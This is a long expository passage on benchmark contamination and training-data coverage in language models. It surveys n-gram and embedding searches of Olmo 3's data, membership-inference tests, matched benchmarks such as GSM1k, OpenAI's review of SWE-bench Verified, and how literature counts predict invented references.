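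Xu and colleagues used a compressed index that takes up 44% as much space as the text, which let them index 46 terabytes. But counting a long phrase can take up to 25 seconds, and searching for two phrases in the same document is impractical. This limits the index's use for measuring coverage, because the number of documents containing both phrases predicted accuracy on trivia questions.

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from a model's answer. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. Searching the 4.6 trillion tokens behind one OLMo 2 model takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average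 length. The system runs without GPUs but needs 40 terabytes of fast storage.

In one example, the model solved an AIME problem, and OLMoTrace found a line of its working in the post-training data. The line calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10. Many problems use that calculation, so the match shows coverage of one component but is almost no evidence of whether the model had seen the problem. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading a match as the cause of an answer.

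Small changes to code can also hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that occur in many files, so OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first for longer passages.

A search that finds no match is weak evidence that the model learned nothing relevant. *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Ken Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model, collected texts that it could complete word for word, deleted those texts from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. When the researchers also deleted everything that shared a short run of tokens with the texts, the figure fell to about 1%.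 Some of the texts that could still be completed had near-copies that the filter had missed. Others were predictable, such as a list that continues from Part III to Part IV.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on versions of a new text garbled with random capitals and stray tokens. These versions shared no n-grams with the original, but after a few training steps the model could write out the original.

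### Do phrase counts predict wrong answers?

If shared wording is a good measure of coverage, models should do better on questions whose phrases are common in their training data. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, using two small models trained on RedPajama. They split each question into runs of one to five tokens, counted how often each run appeared in 1.3 trillion tokens of the training data, and averaged the counts.

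On two sets of trivia questions, the counts predicted right answers only slightly better than chance. When a question the model got right is paired with one it got wrong, the first has the higher score about 60% of the time. The counts had no measurable relationship to right answers on questions about a passage supplied in the prompt, which is unsurprising because the passage contains the answer. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three sets.

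The researchers also trained classifiers to spot wrong answers, with and without the counts. On TriviaQA, adding the counts raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1%, well within the variation between runs. On NQ-Open, accuracy rose from 59% to 73%, but a simple cut-off on the model's own probability already reached 64%. Part of the gain came from spotting cases where the model wrote "Q:" instead of an answer, which has little to do with how well the data covered the question. The classifiers with counts also received the probability of the question's wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counts.

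Exact wording is a poor guide to coverage partly because many ordinary phrases never appear in the corpus. In the NQ-Open questions, 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences are absent from the corpus's 1.3 trillion tokens, including easily understood phrases such as "asked king to send him".

### Searching by meaning

Embeddings represent texts as vectors, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

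cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

It is hard to decide what similarity score makes two texts equivalent. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, treats scores between 0.75 and 0.95 as likely paraphrases and leaves anything higher to exact matching. But any fixed range misclassifies some pairs. When Spiesberger and colleagues checked pairs of programming problems, under 1% of those scoring below 0.35 were duplicates, but so were only 60% to 85% of those scoring above 0.8. A question on American history can score as high against other history questions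 as against its own paraphrase.

Yang and colleagues therefore used similarity only to make a shortlist. For each test item, their program retrieves the most similar training examples and uses a strong language model to check whether each is the same problem. With this method, they found versions of 8% to 18% of the Python tasks in HumanEval in samples of two pretraining corpora. They also found versions of 13% of the tasks in a dataset generated by GPT-3.5, so test problems can leak into training data through model-generated text as well as copied web pages.

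Some developers now routinely check their training data for overlap with benchmark problems. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a judge that labels each shortlisted pair of training example and benchmark problem as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or harmless. The judge marked about 3% of the pairs as severe contamination, and the developers removed those training examples.

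### What a search of Olmo 3's data found

Spiesberger and colleagues carried out the most thorough search of this kind on Olmo 3. They embedded a random 1% of the pretraining and midtraining data and all the post-training data for the Instruct model, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight H100 GPUs, so embedding all the pretraining data at the same speed would take over six months.

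For each problem in MBPP and in a set of 468 CodeForces competition problems, one study took 100 highly similar texts from each of five training datasets. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text posed the same task or a more general one, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. When only the single most similar text was considered, the figures were about 90% and 28%, so the result depends heavily on how many similar texts are checked. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so coverage is again hard to separate from difficulty.

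Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds. They searched only a small part of the pretraining data, and the first judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs and 17% of the MBPP pairs that people had labelled as a special case and its more general version. But the first judge also accepted about 5% of the MBPP pairs that people had rejected. At that rate, 100 unrelated texts would produce about five false duplicates, so almost every problem would appear to have at least one. The second judge should have removed many of these, and about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were duplicates, far more than such errors could produce. The 100% figure may therefore be a little high, but most MBPP problems surely have duplicates.

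The definition of a duplicate matters more than the judge's mistakes. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems were different but could be solved with the same algorithm. For example, one MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the first problem becomes the second.

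A model that has learned to find the largest sum still has to identify this conversion, so the pair belongs at the level of coverage for examples of the method. Saying that all of MBPP has semantic duplicates is therefore a much weaker claim than saying that all of it leaked.

Ordinary filters would have caught few of the duplicates. GPT-4's 50-character rule found 6.5% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.3% for MBPP, and all the tested methods together found 10.9% and 0.6%. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered the data, which presumably removed the copies that were easiest to detect, so the same methods would probably catch a larger share in unfiltered data.

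The search also found exact copies. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which clues determine, for instance, who owns which pet. At least 49.5% of these puzzles were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training. For puzzles with a grid of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. N-gram matching should find such copies easily, so the developers probably applied it incorrectly. They have since corrected the error.

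Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason. They may be right, but reinforcement learning can also improve reasoning more generally. The score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, on data in which they found no duplicates.

### What training on duplicates does

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark. They used language models to create the semantic duplicates and Claude Opus 4.5 to write worked reasoning for each example. They tested the model on both halves of the benchmark and on a control, another benchmark from a related area. If the model improved on the half without duplicates but not on the control, that would be shallow generalisation.

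The controls were TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. All figures are percentages of correct answers. The rows marked "None" show the scores before fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | New stories with the same logic | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
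| MuSR | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases with reordered clues and new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
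| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP | Most similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, which here consists of murder mysteries, both halves improved equally while the control stayed flat. The model had evidently learned something general about solving these mysteries, because remembering particular stories would have helped on only one half. Some of the improvement came from the quality of the worked reasoning, since accuracy rose only to about 82% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it.

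The flat scores on TrueDetective, the control, are weak evidence that the improvement was shallow. TrueDetective also consists of mysteries, but Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, and guessing would give about 24%. The test may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates helped the model, but semantic duplicates made it worse on both halves. To make the semantic duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced the categories (colours with shapes, for example), reordered the clues and paraphrased the result. They tentatively suggest that these changes together made the puzzles and their worked reasoning too different from the test. The experiment is also hard to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the puzzles.

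The MBPP result doesn't fit the definition of shallow generalisation. Training on semantic duplicates, which are reworded tasks with new solutions, raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score. Training on exact duplicates did not raise the HumanEval score. The semantic duplicates apparently taught the model something about writing Python that was useful on another test.

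A further experiment used a more realistic dose. From the MBPP search, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that a given test item has about 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples. They therefore made four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR items and put these 500 examples into a set of 10,000 ordinary ones. After ten passes through the data, three models scored as follows on the other 125 items:

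| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy by 10 or 11 points in all three models, although part of the gap for Olmo 3 appeared because the version trained without duplicates got worse in the later passes. The amount of duplication is realistic for a single item, but because all 125 items had duplicates, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The estimated duplication rate comes from short Python tasks, which are very common in training data, while the search found no duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows what could happen to a benchmark as widely copied as MBPP, but probably overstates what has happened to MuSR.

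### Why similar text is not the same as coverage

Training on the most similar non-duplicates did not clearly help on any of the three benchmarks, as it should have if similarity were coverage.

The three results differ in strength. On MuSR, even the closest texts were not very similar, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. On MBPP, the difference between training on similar texts (48.8%) and on semantic duplicates (53.6%) could be due to chance. The ZebraLogic result is the clearest. Apart from the exact copies, most of the closest texts were much easier logic puzzles of the same kind, and training on the closest texts cut accuracy from 37% to 23%. Perhaps the model learned to give short solutions that only work for easy puzzles.

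An embedding mostly reflects a text's subject, wording and style, not what a model could learn from it. The judge comes much closer to measuring coverage because it assesses whether solving one problem is enough to solve the other. But running the judge on every training text would cost far too much, so it only assesses texts that the embedding ranks as similar to the benchmark problem. It may therefore miss a text that teaches the right method in different words from the problem's.

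## How can one tell whether a closed model has seen a problem?

All of these searches need the training data, which the developers of most leading models keep secret. Outsiders have to use a coverage proxy, which is a public count or a test of the model that stands in for the data. They can look for signs of memorization in the text a model writes or in the probabilities it assigns, or compare its scores on old and new problems. Any of these tests can flag a problem the model never saw or miss one it did.

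### Can the model finish the problem?

The riddle study checked whether models could continue a riddle from its first 40%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on mathematics benchmarks in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They gave each model the beginning of a problem, let it continue with the most probable token at every step, and counted a success only if the continuation matched the rest of the problem exactly. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of two models completed. Anyone can download these models, but their training data is secret.

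| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given 80% | Given 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, given 80% | Given 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Nobody could guess the last 40% of so many problems word for word, so much of MATH-500 was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

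False alarms come from endings that are easy to guess. Both models came out before the 2025 AIME competition, yet each completed a few of the competition's problems when given the first 80% of the text. AIME problems often end with a stock request to find the sum of two numbers. Cutting the problems off earlier removed these false alarms.

A low completion rate is harder to interpret. MinervaMath was public well before either model came out, but neither could complete it. It may not have been in their training data, or it may have appeared there too few times for them to memorise it. The test also misses reworded copies, and as Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out, a developer could train a model not to reveal its training data.

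A model that can complete a problem hasn't necessarily memorised the answer. Wu and colleagues also gave the model only 60% of each problem and checked whether its continuation contained the right answer. Qwen's did for 53.6% of MATH-500 and 2% of LiveMathBench. But a model that has filled in the missing text can then solve the problem in the ordinary way, and Qwen writes out its working in the example they print.

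A training experiment gave some further evidence of memorisation. Other researchers had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's MATH-500 score even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this with Qwen but not with Llama. On newly generated arithmetic expressions, only correct rewards reliably helped Qwen. They conclude that the random rewards had merely brought out memorised answers. That is plausible, but long arithmetic differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They also found that much of the apparent gain came from Qwen adapting to the chat format.

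### Do the probabilities give it away?

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The usual clue is that a model tends to find text it has trained on less surprising. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the most surprising tokens, because an unseen text should contain a few that the model thought very unlikely. Their score is

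Min-K%(x) = (1/E) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the k% of tokens in the text x with the lowest probabilities, and E is the number of those tokens. The researchers used k = 20. In a text of ten tokens, this picks out two. If the model gave those two probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, the score is (ln 0.01 + ln 0.04)/2, or about −3.9. If it gave them 0.1 and 0.2, the score is about −2.0. A tester would say that the model has seen the text if the score is above some threshold.

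Researchers usually judge such tests by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Shi and colleagues compared Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017, which the models had presumably trained on, with pages about events from 2023 or later. The average AUC across five models was 0.72.

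Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that much of this success may come from differences in date between the seen and unseen texts. They tested Pythia on texts from the Pile's training and test sets, which cover the same period. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.517 on Wikipedia articles, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. When they replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards, the AUC rose to 0.719. A model assigns low probability to new names and events, whatever else was in its training data.

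One study tested five membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data, on seven kinds of text. None reached an AUC of 0.6 except on computer code. One likely reason is that models usually go through their pretraining data about once, so a single text leaves little trace. Another is that unseen text can overlap with the training data. In the Pile's Wikipedia test articles, over 30% of the seven-word runs also occur in the training data.

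*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training data, so it may wrongly flag plainly worded school mathematics problems. Tests can also miss training texts that have been slightly edited. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones, then set the detection threshold so that 10% of unseen texts would be wrongly flagged. A test based on the average probability of the tokens flagged under 3% of the edited texts, a lower rate than for texts the model had never seen.

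Membership inference can do better on benchmark items under favourable conditions. Shi and colleagues inserted 200 items from each of four benchmarks into 27 million tokens of ordinary text, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the mixture, and tested whether the inserted items could be distinguished from others in the same benchmarks. The AUC averaged 0.86. When they cut the learning rate tenfold, it fell on every benchmark, including from 0.91 to 0.64 on a set of yes-or-no questions. Membership inference might therefore detect a leak late in training but miss the same items scattered among trillions of pretraining tokens.

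Newer studies have found similar results. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports that Min-K% had average AUCs of 0.56 to 0.62 across five open models, depending on text length. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried an attack that needs much more computation because it involves training many reference models for comparison. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings, and outsiders lack the resources to use it on a leading model.

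Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the attacks do work when one pools many documents. By a rough calculation, this might take thousands. If the scores of seen and unseen texts follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.52 means that their averages are about 0.07 standard deviations apart. With 1,000 texts of each kind, this gap is about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 of each, it is about 5. Few benchmarks are that large, and the tester would also need thousands of unseen items of the same kind and date.

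### A test that needs only text

Models such as GPT-4 return text without the probabilities that Min-K% requires. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends the completion test to give credit for partial matches. Its N-Gram Coverage Attack gives the model the first half of a text and asks it to write the rest, usually 50 times. For each attempt, a program calculates the share of words in the real ending that belong to a run of at least L words also found in the model's version. (This "coverage" is the overlap between two texts, not the amount of relevant training data.) The tester then combines these shares into one score, for instance by taking the highest, and compares it with a threshold.

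Suppose the real ending is "then pour from it until the small jug is full" and the model writes "and pour from it until the other jug is full". With L = 3, the matching runs are "pour from it until the" and "jug is full". They contain 8 of the 10 words, so the score is 0.8, although the model's ending would fail a test for exact completion.

On extracts from books, the attack had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.91 for GPT-3.5, but the unseen books were all newer than the seen ones. To reduce the effect of dates, Hallinan and colleagues built a harder set from Wikipedia articles whose text had changed. They treated the version from the end of 2016 as seen and the version from 2024 or later as unseen. The table compares the AUC on this set with that on a set where the old and new articles were about different subjects.

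| Model | Different articles | Two versions of one article |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The high scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o seem to come mostly from the difference between old and new subjects. A model can write plausibly about an event from 2015 without having memorised any particular article on it. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that the low scores in the last column reflect better privacy protection in newer models. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which version of an article GPT-4o trained on. If it was a 2023 version, it may be closer to the supposedly unseen version than to the 2016 one.

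On a benchmark, a formulaic ending is again the most likely cause of a false alarm, especially if the tester keeps the best of 50 attempts. Reworded copies remain easy to miss, because the score still depends on shared runs of words.

### Does the model do worse on new problems?

One can also compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training cutoff, as the outside test of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems did. A drop on the newer problems suggests that the model had seen the older ones, but the newer problems may simply be harder. The comparison can also miss a leak if developers added later material in post-training, or if the new problems closely resemble old ones.

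To control for difficulty, researchers can write a new benchmark that closely matches an old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They hired people to write new problems without help from any language model, and matched them to GSM8K on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. The resulting benchmark, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

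Three checks tested how closely GSM1k matches GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Other people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two models that predate GSM8K's publication or were trained on older data also did about equally well on both, but such weak models solve too few problems for this to show much.

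Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models showed a gap, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or none. For a model that solves 80% of each set, the standard error of the gap is about 1.6 points, so chance could explain a gap of 2 points but not 8.

Leaked test items are only part of the explanation. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with clear exceptions. The Llemma models' public training data included a few GSM8K problems, but these models had almost no gap. A version of Mistral trained with feedback on its reasoning steps had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the test items a fairly low probability. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may have collected training data similar to GSM8K, or chosen the version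 of a model that scored best on it.

A small gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k doesn't prove that the model never saw GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company probably didn't keep GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. More likely, the model was good enough at arithmetic that having seen the problems no longer made a difference. Even Phi-2, which scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, solved over half of the new problems.

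More recent models also score lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports drops of 2 to 7 points for the SDAR-Chat family, including a drop from 86.1% to 82.6% for the 4-billion-parameter version, and interprets them as a sign of possible contamination. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that such a gap could also come from unmatched differences between the sets or from a model's adaptation to GSM8K's style. It proposes first checking whether superficial features alone can distinguish the two sets. GSM1k is also becoming less useful as unseen material, because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025.

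Even a perfectly matched new test rules out only some kinds of coverage. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, make this point with forecasting models, which learn from sequences of numbers and predict how new ones will continue. They tested 13 forecasting methods, including six pretrained models, on data from 2026. All six were already public by then, so none could have memorised the test data.

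The pretrained models had their largest advantage in forecasting visits to Wikipedia pages. On weekly data, the best of them had 28% less error than the best classical method. Wikipedia traffic up to late 2023 makes up most of the training data for one pretrained family, Google's TimesFM. Because Wikipedia traffic might simply suit pretrained models, the researchers compared TimesFM with another pretrained family, Chronos, on the same series. In rankings of the six models, TimesFM averaged 0.53 places higher than Chronos on Wikipedia traffic but only 0.09 places higher on everything else.

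The effect is modest, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi call it an association because TimesFM could be better at Wikipedia traffic for some other reason. TimesFM is also a different kind of model, but the distinction applies to language models too. A high score on newly written jug puzzles shows that a model can solve jug puzzles it hasn't seen, but not that it could solve an unfamiliar type of puzzle.

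### The case of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting its scores on a widely used programming benchmark. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. The original fixes and the discussions of them are public.

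OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models on every task. GPT-5 had the description, the original fix and the tests, and could try different prompts over 15 turns to elicit details from the other model. OpenAI used one language model to judge how much new information came out, and another to check that GPT-5's prompts hadn't disclosed too much in the strongest cases. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published, and these examples vary in strength.

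| Model | What GPT-5 supplied | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Task number and part of the description | The file, the method and the exact new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Task number and a summary of the change | A code comment word for word, and the four lines of code below it |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Task number only | Most of the description, and the changed line with its position in the file |

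OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact fix, but the model put the new condition two lines too early, where it would behave differently. Claude's answer is surprisingly precise, but it quotes lines that the fix deleted. Those lines were already in the project's public code, so the model could have learned them without seeing the fix or the benchmark. Gemini's answer is the best evidence, because the model could infer almost none of the details from a bare task number. But that number comes from the original discussion on GitHub, where the model could have read about the fix. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could reproduce.

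Leaks would raise scores, but OpenAI also found faults in the tests that would lower them. It took the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions. Others checked for features it didn't mention. In one case, the original change fixed three problems, but the description covered only one.

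That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every task except these would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time, 80.9%. The engineers could find these faults by comparing each task's description with its tests, without knowing what a model had memorised.

The faulty tests also helped detect leaks. Programming skill alone is rarely enough to pass a test that requires a name the description doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required an option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning included the fact that Django, the project being tested, had added this option around version 4.1. This is strong evidence that the model was trained on text about the change. It isn't evidence that the training data included the benchmark, because Django's release notes also describe the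 option, and a good programming assistant ought to have been trained on them.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after its probes found fewer and milder signs of contamination there and no model produced a complete fix word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were also broken, which can make a benchmark a poor measure of ability even if it has few leaks.

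### What developers disclose

Developers could settle many of these questions by searching their own data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues examined the main models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found that only nine came with adequate information about overlap with test sets. Four had public training data. The developers of the other five, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Writer and Apple, had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. The researchers checked only whether this information existed and was reasonably specific, not whether the method was good.

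Some companies have changed their practice since then. Nvidia had published no analysis for its model in the survey, but its 2026 report on Nemotron 3.5 includes one. One developer's report isn't enough to tell how common such analyses have become.

A published contamination figure also depends heavily on the method used. OpenAI's analysis for GPT-4 counted as adequate disclosure, although its 50-character rule misses nearly all semantic duplicates. Outsiders also can't notice a developer's mistakes if the training data is secret. Olmo 3's data is public, which let outsiders notice the mistake with its ZebraLogic puzzles.

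## Can coverage of a technical field be estimated, and does the estimate predict failure?

All the tests for closed models start from particular benchmark items. Someone who wants to use a model in a whole field, such as a little-used programming language or a narrow branch of engineering, often has no benchmark to start from. They could instead count how much public material the field has, but the count may not reflect the training data well, and a field with little material may also be hard for reasons unrelated to coverage.

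### What can one count?

Different counts correspond to different kinds of coverage.

| What one counts | What it mostly covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Public code repositories | Worked examples | Owners don't have to label their projects, and a project about a language may contain few programs in it |
| Scholarly papers | Facts and terms | The full text may be behind a paywall, and a search word may have several meanings |
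| Textbook chapters | Methods | One widely copied book may matter more than ten obscure ones |
| Forum questions with answers | Problems of the same type | Beginners' questions dominate |

Such counts can differ by factors of many thousands, so researchers usually compare their logarithms. In May 2026, GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, listed 684,596 repositories (projects) under Python and 11 under a joke language called Shakespeare. The base-10 logarithms of these counts are 5.8 and 1.0. On an ordinary scale, languages with 11 and 2,000 repositories would both look like zero next to Python.

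Logarithms also suit the way accuracy tends to grow. In Kandpal and colleagues' study of trivia questions, BLOOM gained roughly 10 points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents. A further advantage is that a count can be too low without spoiling the comparison. If a source finds only a fraction c of the material S in every field, then

log(cS) = log c + log S

and every field's score shifts by the same amount. The comparison fails if the source misses more in some fields than in others.

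Developers also change the mix before and after pretraining. They remove duplicates and pages they consider low-quality, which may affect some fields much more than others. They add text written by other models, so a subject rare on the web can become common in training. In post-training, they concentrate on skills customers pay for. A public count reflects none of these choices. Even a count from real web text can rank tasks in the wrong order, as when GPT-4 did better on letter shifts of 1 and 3 than on the far more common shift of 13.

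### Facts: scholarly references

Language models asked for references often invent plausible ones. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of papers on a topic predicts how often this happens. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "biometric voter registration". An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with online catalogues, and another language model judged whether the work was relevant. The researchers multiplied the two results to get a quality score between 0 and 1.

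One of the researchers co-founded the checking service, so the other four assessed it. The service's ratings matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference. All its errors were failures to confirm real works, nearly always because the model had got some detail wrong.

As a proxy for coverage, Smith and colleagues used the number of works in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, whose title or abstract matched the topic. They fitted a curve to 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

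quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Its curve is nearly flat at both ends and steepest where σ(z) = 0.5, so extra works make the most difference when a model has partly learned a topic.

Both coefficients are positive, but model size has a much larger effect than the number of works on a topic. On this curve, a model with a tenth of the parameters does equally well only if the topic has about 1,600 times as many works. Even where the curve is steepest, a tenfold increase in works raises quality by only about 0.11.

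The table shows the formula applied to two topics, climate change, which has 1,222,665 works, and preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. The last row gives the measured scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and was not among the 16 models.

| Model size | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, predicted | 0.26 | 0.04 |
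| 70 billion, predicted | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion, predicted | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1.6 trillion, predicted | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, measured | 0.90 | 0.43 |

The prediction is very close for the common topic and too high for the rare one. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its parameters for each token, and models that do this tended to fall below the curve. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published constants give about 33 trillion. Both figures extend the curve so far beyond the models used to fit it that they are little more than illustrations.

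The curve accounts for 60% of the variance in the 384 scores (16 models on 24 topics). Model size alone accounts for 42%, and the topic counts add 18 percentage points. The predictions are useful given how crude the count is, but they miss large differences between models of the same size. The 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, for example, scored 0.32 and 0.05 respectively. The two companies' training data or methods must differ in some way that affects the scores and that a count of papers doesn't measure.

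Smith and colleagues motivate the curve with superposition, in which a network stores more facts than it has independent directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Two random directions in a space of N dimensions overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. If repetition strengthens a fact, a model can recall the fact once its strength exceeds this interference. Adding parameters reduces the interference, while training on more text strengthens the facts. The researchers say that their data are consistent with this account, but that other explanations could produce much the same curve.

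### Does a long list of papers mean better coverage or more right answers?

A model asked for ten references on education can choose the ten it remembers best from 5.9 million works. Ten good references on rural school dropout would be almost a third of the works OpenAlex lists on that topic. Education would therefore be easier even if the model had seen each paper equally often. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not separate how often the training data repeats a fact from how many facts there are to choose from.

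Comparing papers within topics largely avoids this problem. The references that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Across ten models, larger ones generally recalled less-cited papers. Other texts presumably mention highly cited papers more often, so this is better evidence that repetition matters than the comparison of topics. It is still only a correlation, and a larger model that gets more references right has to include less-cited papers anyway.

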